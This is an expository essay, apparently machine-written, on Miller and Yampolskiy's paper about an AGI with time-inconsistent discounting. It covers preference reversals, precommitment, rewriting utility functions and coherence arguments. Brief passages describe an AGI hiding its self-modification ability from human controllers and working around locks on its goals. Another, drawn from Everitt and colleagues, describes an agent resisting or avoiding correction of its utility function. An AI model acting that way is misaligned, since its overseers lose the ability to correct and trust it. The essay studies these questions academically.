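# Miller and Yampolskiy's model of an AGI with time-inconsistent preferences

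## Discounting, preference reversals and the paper's claim

Economists model choices between earlier and later benefits by how heavily an agent discounts the future, meaning how much less a reward counts because it arrives later. Under some ways of discounting, an agent makes a plan and later no longer wants to carry it out, even though it has learned nothing new. Economists call such preferences time-inconsistent and have studied them mainly in people, who put off unpleasant jobs and break resolutions. In *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences*, Miller and Yampolskiy (2019) asked what would follow if an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with intellectual abilities as broad as a person's, had such preferences.

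James D. Miller is an economist at Smith College, and Roman Yampolskiy is a computer scientist at the University of Louisville. They posted their manuscript, dated 28 May 2019, on arXiv in June, and the journal *Delphi* published the article later that year. They claim that a rational AGI need not have time-consistent preferences, and that an AGI without them could not rely on its future self to carry out the plans it now thinks best. They open the preprint by accusing AGI theorists who use economists' standard method of discounting of walking into a "trap". In the journal's abstract they are milder, writing that an AGI "might have" time-inconsistent preferences and "would not necessarily be irrational". They argue informally, in a few pages of prose with small formulas and invented examples, and prove no theorem. In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality*,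 Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) took up the related question of why an AGI might change its own goals to influence other agents.

### Utility and present value

A utility function assigns a number to every outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent likes better. When outcomes arrive at different times, the function also needs a rule for combining them. The usual rule is to multiply the utility of each period by a weight and add up the results. The discount function gives each reward a weight that depends on when it arrives. Multiplying a reward by its weight gives its present value, the amount the agent would accept today in its place.

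In the standard version, the weights have the form δ^t, where δ is a fixed number between zero and one and t is the number of periods the agent has to wait. Miller and Yampolskiy give the example of $9 promised for period t, which has a present value of $9 × δ^t. If δ is 0.9, $9 two periods from now is worth $9 × 0.81, or $7.29, so the agent is indifferent between $7.29 now and a guaranteed $9 after the wait. If δ is 0.5, the same promise is worth only $2.25. This is called exponential discounting because each further period shrinks the weight by the same proportion.

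The standard model combines several reasons to care less about a later reward into one number, δ. *Time Discounting and Time Preference* (Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, 2002), the review Miller and Yampolskiy rely on for most of their economics, separates plain impatience from the other reasons, such as the chance that the reward never comes or that the agent's tastes will have changed by then.

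### Why exponential discounters keep to their plans

Suppose that one period from now an agent will have to choose between receiving X on the spot and receiving Y a period later. Today X is one period away and Y is two, so the agent wants its later self to take X if

δX > δ²Y.

When the moment comes, X is immediate and Y is one period away. The agent now takes X if

X > δY.

Dividing both sides of the first inequality by δ gives the second, so today's self and the later self always agree, whatever the values of X, Y and δ. The same holds for any number of rewards. After n periods, the weight on every reward still to come has grown by the same factor, 1/δ^n, which does not change the ranking.

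No other list of weights has this property, if weights depend only on the length of the wait. For the two selves never to disagree, the weight on a reward k + 1 periods away, divided by the weight on a reward k periods away, must be the same number, δ, for every k. An immediate reward has weight 1, so a reward one period away has weight δ, a reward two periods away has weight δ², and so on. The economist Robert Strotz proved the continuous-time version of this result in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955). He showed that a constant rate of discount is both necessary and sufficient for a person who keeps reconsidering a plan to go on confirming it. His theorem supports Miller and Yampolskiy's claim that almost all other forms of discounting lead to inconsistency.

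The theorem has conditions that an AGI might not meet. Strotz distinguished between weights that depend on how far away a date is and weights that depend on the date itself. A person may look forward to champagne on 26 September because the day is near, or because it is their birthday. Only nearness changes as the day approaches. An agent whose weights depended only on calendar dates could therefore use any weights and never overturn a plan. This matters when Miller and Yampolskiy consider how an AGI might repair itself. Frederick and colleagues also point out in a footnote that constant-rate discounting guarantees consistency only if the agent keeps the same rate. An agent that applied δ = 0.9 today and δ = 0.5 tomorrow would discount exponentially on both days and could still go back on its own plan.

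### A reversal between Monday and Tuesday

To illustrate time inconsistency, Miller and Yampolskiy replace δ^t with 1/(1+t), where t counts days. This is the simplest case of hyperbolic discounting, in which weights fall steeply at first and then slowly: 1 for today, 1/2 for tomorrow, 1/3 for the day after. On Monday, the agent knows that on Tuesday it will have to choose between 16 that day and 30 on Wednesday.

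| Reward | Value seen from Monday | Value seen from Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| 16 on Tuesday | 16 × 1/2 = 8 | 16 × 1 = 16 |
| 30 on Wednesday | 30 × 1/3 = 10 | 30 × 1/2 = 15 |

On Monday the agent values the 30 at 10 and the 16 at 8, so it wants its Tuesday self to wait for the 30. On Tuesday it values the 16 at 16 and the 30 at only 15, so it takes the 16. The agent has received no new information and made no arithmetic error. A change of ranking caused only by the passage of time is called a preference reversal.

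The preference reverses because the ratio between neighbouring days' weights changes. Wednesday carries two-thirds of Tuesday's weight when seen from Monday, but only half when seen from Tuesday. The smaller reward is 53 per cent of the larger one, which falls between these ratios, so the agent prefers the 30 on Monday and the 16 on Tuesday. Hyperbolic discounters reverse only some of their choices. With 30 as the later reward, any earlier reward between 15 and 20 would produce the same reversal, while 12 or 25 would not. An exponential discounter applies the same ratio, δ, on both days. It waits for the 30 if δ is above 16/30 and takes the 16 if δ is below 16/30, so its preference does not change between Monday and Tuesday.

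The example also requires that the 16 and the 30 stand for something the agent cannot trade across days, such as enjoyment or the use of resources. Miller and Yampolskiy note that an agent that can borrow and lend freely at an interest rate i will discount money exponentially, with δ = 1/(1+i), because a loan turns a later payment into an earlier one at a fixed price. With access to such a market, the Tuesday agent would no longer reverse its choice, because it could choose the 30, borrow against it, and have more than 16 in hand on Tuesday, unless the lender charged over 87 per cent a day. Such access does not make anyone's preferences time-consistent, and Strotz gave a related warning that discounting at the market rate of interest differs from discounting one's own future satisfaction at a constant rate.

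### Naive and sophisticated agents

A time-inconsistent agent's behavior depends on whether it foresees its own preference reversals. A naive agent assumes that its future self will want what it wants now, while a sophisticated agent correctly predicts the reversals. Miller and Yampolskiy illustrate the difference with a person who prefers to play video games today and clean their room tomorrow. The next day, the person again prefers to play and put off cleaning for a day. A naive person believes each time that they will clean the room tomorrow.

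An example with invented numbers shows how a naive agent can put off cleaning its room indefinitely. Suppose cleaning causes 10 units of displeasure on the day it is done, each day in a dirty room causes 4, and displeasure t days away is weighted by 1/(1+t). Cleaning today gives a total of 10. Cleaning tomorrow gives 4 for today's mess plus half of 10, or 9. Waiting until the day after tomorrow gives about 9.3. Cleaning tomorrow causes the least weighted displeasure, and because the sums are the same every morning, the agent never cleans. On any day, it would have rejected a permanently dirty room if offered that outcome.

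A sophisticated agent with the same preferences does better, because it compares cleaning today with the delay it actually faces. If it knows it would otherwise not clean for another four days, it cleans today, because waiting costs about 10.3 and cleaning today costs 10. This fits a general result in O'Donoghue and Rabin's *Doing It Now or Later*, which models a person who must do something exactly once and can only decide each day whether to do it or wait. When the costs come first and the benefits later, even a very slight bias towards the present can do a naive person serious harm, while a sophisticated person loses little.

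But foresight can also make people worse off, as O'Donoghue and Rabin found for pleasures that are better postponed. A sophisticated person knows that they will give in near the end, which makes holding out until then less worthwhile, so they give in a little earlier. They foresee this too, so they give in earlier still. A naive person, who overestimates their own future patience, may wait longer and end up better off. Accurate self-prediction, which one would expect a very capable AGI to have, therefore does not by itself remove the damage that inconsistent preferences can do.

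The sophisticated agent can also precommit, which means acting now to restrict or penalise what its later self can choose. The room's occupant in Miller and Yampolskiy's example could promise a roommate $1,000 if the room is still dirty after tomorrow, a penalty large enough to make tomorrow's self clean it. If they can't precommit, they could clean half the room today, knowing that tomorrow's self would not do the whole job. Strotz had already distinguished these two responses. He called the second "consistent planning", in which the agent gives up the plan it likes best and picks the best of the plans it will actually follow. His epigraph comes from the *Odyssey*, where Odysseus asks his crew to bind him fast and to tighten the ropes if he begs for release. Strotz wrote that he used a milder form of precommitment himself, taking his academic salary in twelve instalments instead of nine,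 although he could have used the interest.

### How a convenient formula came to look like a requirement of reason

Miller and Yampolskiy complain that AGI theorists borrowed the economists' discount function as if rationality required it, when economists had adopted it for convenience. The history largely supports their claim about economists. Paul Samuelson introduced the formula in a 1937 article, and Fievet (2021), in *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility*, shows that his aim was to infer, from the way a person spreads spending over time, how much satisfaction each level of spending brings. To do that, he had to compare satisfactions at different dates, and he assumed a constant discount rate "for simplicity". Miller and Yampolskiy quote a remark in which he stressed that his assumptions were arbitrary, and at the end of the article he called it "completely arbitrary"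 to suppose that people maximise a discounted sum of satisfactions at all.

Samuelson noticed that a person who reconsidered at every moment would stick to the original plan, and Fievet credits him with seeing the link between exponential discounting and time consistency decades before others formalized it. But he mentioned it as a "less important point" among the limitations of his method, which doesn't suggest that he chose the formula for that reason.

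Samuelson's disclaimer also covers more than Miller and Yampolskiy use it for. He called it arbitrary to assume that satisfaction at each moment depends only on consumption at that moment, and that people add up the satisfaction from all moments. The utility function Miller and Yampolskiy later give their AGI keeps that additive form and changes only the weights on each moment.

Economists soon forgot the caveats. Frederick and colleagues write that the model was quickly accepted because it was simple, and that Tjalling Koopmans gave it more authority in 1960 by deriving it from a set of axioms, although he did not argue that a rational person must accept them. O'Donoghue and Rabin, drawing on a history by George Loewenstein, say that the profession first treated exponential discounting as a useful approximation and later as a basic axiom of rational behaviour. Strotz had resisted this early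 on, as he could find no reason why an individual should have such a special discount function.

The case against AGI theorists has less support. Miller and Yampolskiy cite work by Stephen Omohundro, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nick Bostrom, Nate Soares and Yampolskiy himself to show that these writers model an AGI as an agent with a utility function. They cite no passage in which any of these writers assumes weights of the form δ^t. A utility function can contain any discount function or none, so the citations show that the field left the question open, which is a weaker charge than having answered it wrongly. It is also disputed whether an inconsistent agent is irrational, and economists' usual definition of rationality does not settle the question.

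Miller and Yampolskiy name three ways an AGI could come to have inconsistent preferences: its utility function might emerge unpredictably from its code, it might take its preferences from humans, or its programmers might deliberately choose a utility function that is inconsistent. They are most confident about the first, where they think inconsistency "almost certainly" follows because most ways of discounting produce it. But the share of possible functions that are inconsistent doesn't tell us how likely inconsistency is unless we also know which functions a development process tends to produce. A process that favoured agents with no discounting, for instance, would produce consistent preferences, since weighting all times equally is exponential discounting with δ = 1. Miller and Yampolskiy advise programmers who can choose their AGI's utility function to pick one with time-consistent preferences,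 which would make aligning it with human values somewhat simpler.

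## How an AGI might rewrite or bind its future self

People who foresee their own preference reversals can make promises or put money at stake, but they can do little to change the preferences themselves. An AGI might be able to edit its own preferences. Miller and Yampolskiy knew of no earlier work that modelled a time-inconsistent agent with this ability, and they suggest this is probably because humans mostly lack it.

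In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) made the well-known argument that almost all self-improving systems will protect their utility functions from modification. An agent judges any proposed change by its current goals, and a future self with different goals will usually do worse by that standard. In *AGI-08 Talk*, a lecture transcript, Omohundro (2009) imagined a book-loving agent that acquires the goal of burning books and so works against everything it used to value. He allowed three exceptions. An agent might change its utility function if the function refers to its own stored form, or if it takes up so much memory that deleting unused parts is worthwhile. An agent might also add a taste for revenge and show the change to a possible attacker, who would then have reason to believe its threats.

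Miller and Yampolskiy build on the revenge case. An AGI that would change its utility function to improve other agents' behavior also has a reason to change the function its later selves will have, if those selves disagree with it much as other agents do. In the 2020 follow-up, Miller, Häggström and colleagues applied the idea to bargaining, where an AGI might alter its goals to make its promises credible or to become a poor target for blackmail, provided other agents can at least partly observe the change. If the AGI is instead trying to influence its own later self, no one needs to observe the rewrite, because it changes what that self wants.

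### Fixing the weights to the calendar

Miller and Yampolskiy start with an AGI that maximises

Σ U(r_t) / (1+t),

summed over every period from t = 0 onwards. Here r_t is the amount of resources the AGI consumes t periods from now, and U(r_t) is the utility it gets from them in that period. The AGI then replaces this function with

Σ U(r_t) / (1+t+m),

where m is the number of periods since it made the change. On the day of the change m is 0 and the two formulas agree, so the AGI gives up nothing it currently wants.

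Suppose the agent that had to choose between 16 on Tuesday and 30 on Wednesday rewrites itself on Monday. On Tuesday m is 1, so the agent still divides the 16 by 2 and the 30 by 3, as it did on Monday. It gets 8 and 10, and waits for the 30. A penalty for taking the 16 can lead to the same choice.

| Arrangement made on Monday | Tuesday's value of the 16 | Tuesday's value of the 30 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
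| None | 16 | 15 | Takes the 16 |
| Rewritten utility function | 8 | 10 | Waits |
| Penalty of 1.1 for taking the 16 | 14.9 | 15 | Waits |

Monday's self would give up as much as 2 for either arrangement, since it values the 30 at 10 and the 16 at 8. Under the penalty, Tuesday's self still prefers the 16 and would give up as much as 1 to have the penalty cancelled. A capable AGI might find a way around it. After the rewrite, Tuesday's self no longer prefers the 16, so it has no reason to resist.

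The rewrite works because m cancels out. Once m days have passed, a reward due s days after the rewrite is s − m days away, so its weight is 1/(1 + s − m + m), or 1/(1 + s). Each date therefore keeps the weight it had when the agent made the change. Strotz distinguished such weights, which depend on the calendar date, from weights that depend on how far away the date is. The new weights also make the agent more patient as it ages. Under the old formula, tomorrow always counts half as much as today, but under the new one, it counts 100/101 as much 99 days after the rewrite.

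This is therefore probably not an exception to Omohundro's argument. The AGI rewrites its discount formula to keep its current ranking of outcomes. If it left the formula 1/(1+t) unchanged, it would lose that ranking, because "t periods from now" refers to a different date each day.

Both formulas have a technical fault. The weights 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on add up to infinity, so an AGI that expected a utility of 1 in every period would value its future at infinity, the same as if it expected 2 in every period. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) gives a standard fix, raising the denominator to a power slightly above 1. The sum is then finite for any bounded utility, and the AGI's preference still reverses. With an exponent of 1.1, it values the 16 and the 30 at about 7.5 and 9.0 on Monday, and at 16 and about 14.0 on Tuesday.

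### Two proofs that agents keep their goals

Mathematical versions of Omohundro's argument seem at first to rule out the rewrite. In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2012) studied an agent that chooses both an action and its next policy at every step. A policy is a rule that gives an action for each possible history. He proved that the agent never changes its policy if it switches only for a strict gain, nothing in the environment can read or alter its program, and it discounts by a constant factor, δ, in every period.

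In Hibbard's model, the value of a policy is the utility of the present moment plus δ times the expected value of what follows. He argues by contradiction. Suppose the agent does better by switching to a new policy. Then there must be some next observation after which the new policy is worth more than the old one:

u + δ × (what follows under the new policy) > u + δ × (what follows under the old policy).

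The present utility, u, is the same on both sides, and δ is positive, so both cancel. The continuation under the new policy would therefore have to be worth more than the one under the old policy. But the old policy, by definition, picks the most valuable continuation available at that point, so the agent cannot do better by switching.

Cancelling δ turns the earlier self's comparison into the one the later self will make, but this works only if δ is constant. With hyperbolic weights, there is no single number to cancel, because the ratio between Tuesday's and Wednesday's weights changes from Monday to Tuesday. The new policy can then be better by Monday's weights while the old one is best by Tuesday's, so the proof no longer reaches a contradiction. Hibbard allows other discount functions earlier in his paper but switches to a constant factor for this proof, explaining that simple recursive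 formulas require it.

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) proved in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* that every optimal policy makes only harmless changes to itself, even if the agent breaks ties arbitrarily. This is stronger than Hibbard's earlier result that at least one optimal policy does not modify itself. The theorem applies to what they call realistic agents, which judge the future by their present utility function and correctly predict how a modified self would act. However such an agent modifies itself, its actions in the situations it actually reaches will be as good, by its original utility function, as those the original policy would have chosen.

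The other two designs do badly in their analysis. An agent that scores the future by whatever utility function it will have by then gets the best score by installing one that gives every outcome the maximum. An agent that ignores the effects of self-modification is indifferent between a harmless change and a ruinous one. But all three designs use a fixed discount factor, so this theorem doesn't cover a hyperbolic discounter either.

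Neither proof contradicts Miller and Yampolskiy, because both concern agents that have no inconsistency to repair. Hibbard's reasoning even suggests that an AGI that repaired its preferences by tying its weights to dates would have no reason to undo the change. Tuesday's self would use the same weights for Tuesday and Wednesday as Monday's self did. Subtracting Tuesday's utility from both sides leaves the sum that the later self will maximise, so his argument still holds as long as the sums are finite.

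### Whether an agent can accept its later preferences

Miller and Yampolskiy also argue that an AGI with time-inconsistent preferences cannot find its later self's choices acceptable, which they describe as true "tautologically". A utility function includes the weights an agent puts on each period. If the agent were content for its later self to apply different weights, they reason, those would already be its own weights, and its preferences would be consistent.

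The tautology shows that Monday's self prefers the 30 to the 16, but not that it would force Tuesday's self to wait, because an agent can disagree with a choice and still let someone else make it. Suppose Monday's self also gets 3 units of utility from leaving Tuesday's self free to choose. It then prefers standing aside, worth 8 + 3 = 11, to forcing the wait, worth 10, though it would be happier still if Tuesday's self chose to wait. Miller and Yampolskiy could rightly reply that the extra 3 belongs in the utility function. But then Σ U(r_t)/(1+t) is not the whole function, and it doesn't by itself imply that the AGI would interfere.

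The argument also doesn't account for foresight. A naive agent ranks the options the same way on Monday but sees no need for a rewrite, because it expects to wait for the 30 anyway. Only a sophisticated agent would want one. A highly capable AGI may well be sophisticated, but that is an assumption about how it plans, not part of the definition of utility.

### Reasons to leave the function alone

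Miller and Yampolskiy give six reasons why an AGI might keep an inconsistent utility function, at least for a time. The simplest is that the AGI can't change it. Its creators might have locked the function because they believed it matched humanity's needs. Omohundro doubted that such locks would hold, since a system with a strong enough reason to modify itself would treat them as problems to solve. It might build a second agent to run the computations it could not run itself.

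An AGI might also not want to make the change. Its utility function could penalise self-modification directly, though Omohundro thought a built-in revulsion would only lead the system to look for a workaround. Miller and Yampolskiy add a subtler case, with an analogy to a person who wants to marry someone extremely charitable but dislikes coming second to strangers. Removing the dislike might mean changing too much of themselves, so they live with the conflict. The analogy is loose because this person's wishes conflict at a single moment and removing one would mean giving up something they now care about, whereas the AGI would give up nothing it wants at the time of the rewrite.

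An AGI under human control might also delay the change to avoid revealing that it can modify itself.

Rewriting its preferences would also take an AGI time. Miller and Yampolskiy imagine an AGI racing to claim the resources of an expanding universe, where every nanosecond of delay puts some of them permanently out of reach. It might claim what it can first and repair its preferences later. Postponing the repair by nanoseconds would hardly matter, but a long delay would, because whichever self makes the change locks in its own weights. If the agent in the example waited until Tuesday to rewrite itself, it would lock in its preference for the 16.

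The remaining two reasons are that the AGI might control its later self by other means, and that relativity might interfere with the rewrite.

### Weakening the later self

An AGI that could easily bind its later self would have no need to change its utility function. Miller and Yampolskiy suggest that, besides using ordinary precommitment, it might reduce its later self's intelligence and resources, or restrict and corrupt the information that reaches it. The weakened self would know what its predecessor wanted, that the two of them mostly agree, and that its predecessor was a much better decision-maker. It might then follow its predecessor's instructions rather than risk a serious mistake of its own.

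In the example, a little weakening would be enough because the two selves nearly agree. Suppose Monday's self leaves Tuesday's self able to get the 30 by following instructions, but so confused that any attempt to take the 16 fails with probability p and earns nothing. Tuesday's self obeys if 16 × (1 − p) is less than 15, so p only has to exceed 1/16. If the earlier reward were 19 instead of 16, p would have to exceed 4/19, or about 21 per cent, and Monday's self would gain only 0.5 from obedience instead of 2. In this example, stronger disagreement from the later self means that the earlier self has to do more damage and gains less from obedience.

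Miller and Yampolskiy recognise two limits to sabotaging a future self. The earlier self has to specify what to do in every likely situation, which may be impossible, and a less intelligent future self may make poor decisions. The damage would also affect choices on which the two selves agree. Rewriting the utility function avoids these problems, so sabotage would mainly appeal to an AGI that could not rewrite the function but could still tamper with its own memory or sensors.

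### Whose clock measures m?

The rewritten function depends on how much time has passed since the change. Under relativity, two clocks record different elapsed times if one moves very fast relative to the other or sits in a much stronger gravitational field. Miller and Yampolskiy point out that an AGI expecting to travel near the speed of light, or close to a black hole, would have to account for this.

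Suppose an AGI rewrites itself on Earth and immediately leaves on a round trip at about 87 per cent of the speed of light. Ten days pass on Earth and five on board. When it returns, it can have 90 at once or 100 a day later. If it counts Earth days, m = 10 and the two days have weights of 1/11 and 1/12. The 100 is then worth about 92 today, so the AGI waits, as it would have wanted when it left. If it counts days on board, m = 5 and the weights are 1/6 and 1/7. The 100 is then worth only about 86, so the AGI takes the 90 and the preference reversal returns. In that case, a copy that had stayed on Earth would disagree with the traveller, even though both started with the same preferences.

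Miller and Yampolskiy add that a later self could exploit this by choosing or avoiding such journeys to change how much time had elapsed for it, so an earlier self would have to plan countermeasures. They worry that relativity takes away the "absolute yardstick" that the rewrite requires, but a single reference clock, such as one on Earth, would be enough. The AGI could work out that clock's reading from a record of its own movements. The original function had the same gap, since "t periods from now" doesn't specify whose periods to count. Small timing errors would also do little harm. Lattimore and Hutter proved that the loss from changing weights over time is small when the differences between the weights are small in total.

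An exponential discounter avoids the returning traveller's problem. Its discount function doesn't include m, so after the journey the traveller and the copy at home would rank their future rewards identically, however much time each of their clocks had recorded.

### Planning around later choices

An AGI that can neither rewrite its function nor bind its later self has to plan around what that self will do. Lattimore and Hutter model this as a game with a separate player for each time step. Each player controls only that step's action and judges the result by that step's weights. In one of their examples, the first player values its favorite plan at 9, but the second player would abandon that plan halfway, leaving an outcome that the first player values at only 5. The first player therefore does best by immediately taking a safe option that it values at 8.

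A plan is an equilibrium in this game if no player, at any point, could do better by changing only their own action. Lattimore and Hutter prove that at least one such plan always exists if the agent has finitely many actions and observations, its rewards are bounded, and the value of the distant future shrinks towards zero. They first cut the game off after a fixed number of steps and find an equilibrium by working backwards from the end. They then show that the solutions to longer and longer games contain a sequence that converges on an equilibrium of the endless game. The plain hyperbolic function meets the last condition only if rewards shrink over time, but the version with an exponent above 1 always meets it.

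But there may be more than one equilibrium. Lattimore and Hutter describe an agent that cares only about the current step and the next one. It can collect a single reward at any time, worth 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third, and so on. A naive agent always plans to collect at the next step, so it never does. A sophisticated agent has two equilibrium plans. If the player at the second step would wait, the first player gains nothing within its two-step horizon by waiting, so it takes the 1/2. If the player at the second step would collect, the first player waits and the agent gets 2/3. Each plan is stable if the players expect it. The first player could try to steer towards the better plan because it moves first, but Lattimore and Hutter thought that how players settle on an equilibrium was surprisingly understudied. This was one of their reasons for recommending time-consistent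 discounting.

### Consistent goals and correction by people

Miller and Yampolskiy give the same advice for the sake of alignment, because an AGI with inconsistent preferences isn't even aligned with its own future self. Consistent preferences would make the AGI's behaviour easier to predict, but wouldn't make the AGI easier to correct.

Everitt and colleagues acknowledged in their 2016 paper that a realistic agent would resist if its designers tried to fix a mistake in its utility function, and that an agent designed to learn its values gradually might modify itself to stop learning. Hyperbolic discounting does not solve this problem, because an AGI that rewrites itself to keep its later preferences from taking over has much the same reason to stop its programmers from replacing its current preferences.

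*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) later showed that the resistance depends on how the agent plans. It considers agents that always plan with their current reward function, although a user may later change it. Such agents can be time-inconsistent for a reason unrelated to discounting, because each change of reward function can overturn the old plan. In one example, an agent moves around a grid collecting rocks because its reward function mistakenly favours them. If it passes the user, the user corrects the function to favour diamonds. An agent that takes its own inconsistency into account avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. An agent that ignores its inconsistency plans as though its present goals will control all its future actions, so it has no reason to avoid the user. It accepts the correction and collects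 diamonds.

An agent that ignores future changes to its reward function won't protect the function from accidents either. Everitt and colleagues therefore say the choice between the two designs depends on whether it matters more to protect the function or to let the user change it. The way the agent discounts also affects this choice. An agent that plans as though its present self will make every later decision is what economists call naive, and with hyperbolic discounting it could put off an unpleasant job forever. With exponential discounting, its plans would change only when it learned something new or someone changed its goals. Programmers who want to be able to correct an AGI by changing its goals therefore have a further reason to follow Miller and Yampolskiy's advice.

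## Does coherence require exponential discounting?

If rationality required exponential discounting, a rational AGI would adopt it whatever its programmers chose. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the AGI theorists whom Miller and Yampolskiy cite, argued for something close to this in *Against Discount Rates*, a blog post from 21 January 2008. His main objection to discounting was moral, and it applied to the exponential kind too. At 5 per cent a year, he wrote, saving one person from torture today would be worth the torture of 168 people a century later. MinibearRex (2011), in *[SEQ RERUN] Against Discount Rates*, a notice reintroducing the post on the discussion site LessWrong, repeated a one-line summary of it, that we shouldn't care less about the future than about the present.

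Yudkowsky added a separate argument against every discount function that isn't exponential. An agent with such a function might pay a dollar in 2008 to ensure that its future self gets option A in 2011 rather than option B in 2010, then pay another dollar in 2009 to get B after all. Coherence arguments like this one are meant to show that an agent whose preferences violate some condition will accept a sure loss.

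Economists drew much the same lesson from Strotz's theorem that only a constant discount rate lets a person keep confirming a plan. In *The Normative Standard for Future Discounting*, Callender (2021) describes how the theorem turned Samuelson's convenient formula into a standard of rationality, although Samuelson had denied that the formula had any bearing on welfare or ethics. Dhami's 2016 textbook calls one set of axioms for exponential discounting the "axioms of rationality for time discounting".

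### Paying twice for nothing

The agent with weights of 1/(1+t) can suffer a loss of this kind. Suppose that on Monday it has a claim to 16 on Tuesday. A dealer offers to exchange this for a claim to 30 on Wednesday, for an immediate fee of 1. Monday's self values the 30 at 2 more than the 16, so it accepts. On Tuesday the dealer offers to swap back for a fee of 0.5. Tuesday's self values the 16 at 1 more than the 30, so it accepts again. The agent now has the 16 it started with but has paid a fee on both days, so it is worse off under any discount function.

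A naive agent pays on Monday because it expects to keep the 30. A sophisticated agent knows that it would swap back on Tuesday, so it refuses the first exchange and keeps its 16.

But foresight doesn't always help. In *Rationality and Future Discounting*, Ahmed (2018) constructed two offers that an agent accepts even if it foresees both. His example uses much steeper changes in weights, but the trap also works on an agent with weights of 1/(1+t). Suppose the agent is due to receive 60 units on Tuesday and 60 on Wednesday. On Monday a trader offers it 33 more units on Wednesday in return for 20 of its Tuesday units. On Tuesday the trader offers it 18 more units that day in return for 35 of its Wednesday units.

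| Offers accepted | Received on Tuesday | Received on Wednesday | Total value seen from Monday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 60 | 60 | 50 |
| Monday's only | 40 | 93 | 51 |
| Tuesday's only | 78 | 25 | 47.3 |
| Both | 58 | 58 | 48.3 |

Tuesday's self accepts its offer whatever happened on Monday, because it values 35 on Wednesday at only 17.5. Monday's self can foresee this but can't prevent it, so it has to choose between the last two rows of the table. It accepts its own offer, and the agent ends up with 58 on each day instead of 60. Refusing the dealer's exchange protected the sophisticated agent because it then had nothing to swap back. Refusing Monday's offer gives no such protection, because Tuesday's offer comes either way. An AGI that could rewrite its preferences on Monday would accept the first offer, refuse the second and get the outcome worth 51.

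### Can two selves disagree and both be rational?

Miller and Yampolskiy do not discuss sure losses and rely on economists' usual definition of rationality. Under this definition, a rational agent has preferences that are complete (it can compare any two options), transitive (if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C) and reflexive (it counts every option as at least as good as itself), and it acts to maximise its utility. Monday's self meets these conditions when it ranks the 30 above the 16, and so does Tuesday's self when it reverses the ranking. The two rankings contradict each other only if they must belong to one set of preferences. Miller and Yampolskiy quote the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who described a person's life as a succession of selves whose preferences may be incompatible. They reason that two people can disagree without either being irrational, so an agent and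 its past self can too.

The definition supports Miller and Yampolskiy only because it concerns preferences at a single moment. The coherence argument adds a condition on how preferences at different moments fit together, and a definition that omits this condition can't show that it is mistaken. The comparison with two people also has a drawback for their view. If one neighbour pays a builder to put up a fence and the other pays to have it removed, neither needs to be irrational, but both would have done better to agree on no fence and keep their money. The agent's two selves are in a similar position, since both would prefer 60 on each day to 58.

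Callender doubts that a risk of exploitation makes anyone irrational. To exploit a hyperbolic discounter, someone has to know when its preferences will change and at what prices it will trade, and the discounter may reasonably expect never to meet such a person. He also argues that people's tastes, knowledge and values change, so their later choices need not match their earlier preferences. Someone who bought a bright orange car because they had wanted one ten years ago would seem strange rather than rational. This second objection is a weak defense of hyperbolic discounting, because the agent in the example changes its ranking overnight without learning anything.

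Ahmed is cautious about calling preferences of this kind irrational. He thinks the possibility of exploitation is a reason to do so, and that the preferences are inefficient in any case, because the agent deprives itself of something it cares about. The inefficiency alone gives an AGI a motive to repair its preferences, whether or not they are irrational.

### Which weights are consistent

Lattimore and Hutter worked out exactly which discount functions prevent reversals. They allow an agent to use a new list of weights at every moment. Write d(k, t) for the weight that the agent gives, at moment k, to a reward arriving on date t. Their Theorem 13 states that the agent is time-consistent if and only if, for every moment k, there is a number α_k such that

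d(k, t) = α_k × d(1, t) for every date t from k onwards.

The lists are consistent only if each later one is a rescaled copy of the first, which leaves all rankings unchanged. To prove that no other lists are consistent, Lattimore and Hutter consider a choice between one reward on an earlier date and another on a later date, with the amounts set so that the first self is indifferent. A later self that weights the two dates in a different ratio is not indifferent, so a small change to one of the rewards makes the two selves choose differently.

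The agent with weights of 1/(1+t) fails this test, because the ratio between its weights for Tuesday and Wednesday changes overnight. Strotz had shown that if weights depend only on delay, only exponential discounting passes.

If the weights are attached to calendar dates, they can have any shape without making the agent inconsistent. Lattimore and Hutter note that every consistent scheme has this form, apart from rescaling. One of their examples is an agent that counts all rewards before a fixed date equally and ignores everything afterwards. Yudkowsky complained in his post about would-be AGI builders who proposed a planning horizon of a thousand years, because an AGI with that horizon would be willing to blow up the galaxy in 1,001 years. If the horizon ended on a fixed date, the AGI would never reverse a preference, so coherence arguments wouldn't rule it out, even though it would be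 dangerous.

### How likely is an inconsistent AGI?

Miller and Yampolskiy claim that an emergent utility function would "almost certainly" be inconsistent, but whether this is true depends on which ways of discounting one counts. They are right about weights that depend only on delay, because a single number, δ, determines each consistent list of weights, while an arbitrary list needs a separate number for every delay. They are also right about agents that draw up an unrelated list at every moment. But if the weights are fixed to dates, every list is consistent. Their claim therefore assumes that an emergent utility function would measure time from the present, and they give no argument for this.

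Some AGIs might have no such reference point. If an AGI's goal ranked whole histories of the world without mentioning the present, the passage of time alone would not change its ranking. Other designs measure time from the present. Lattimore and Hutter give the example of game-playing programs that search a fixed number of moves ahead, so the horizon moves forward every turn. They add that serious inconsistency seems rare in practice, presumably because few games reward players for endlessly putting things off.

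Under Theorem 13, an agent is inconsistent if it would reverse a preference in at least one possible situation, even one it never meets. Callender gives the example of an agent with weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.24, which are almost exponential. The agent reverses its preference only when the smaller reward is worth between 48 and 50 per cent of the larger one. Even if most emergent utility functions were inconsistent, many might rarely cause trouble.

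### Earlier versions of the repair

Miller and Yampolskiy propose a rewritten utility function that fixes the weights to dates, so by Theorem 13 it prevents reversals. Lattimore and Hutter described the general method in 2011, but Miller and Yampolskiy do not cite them.

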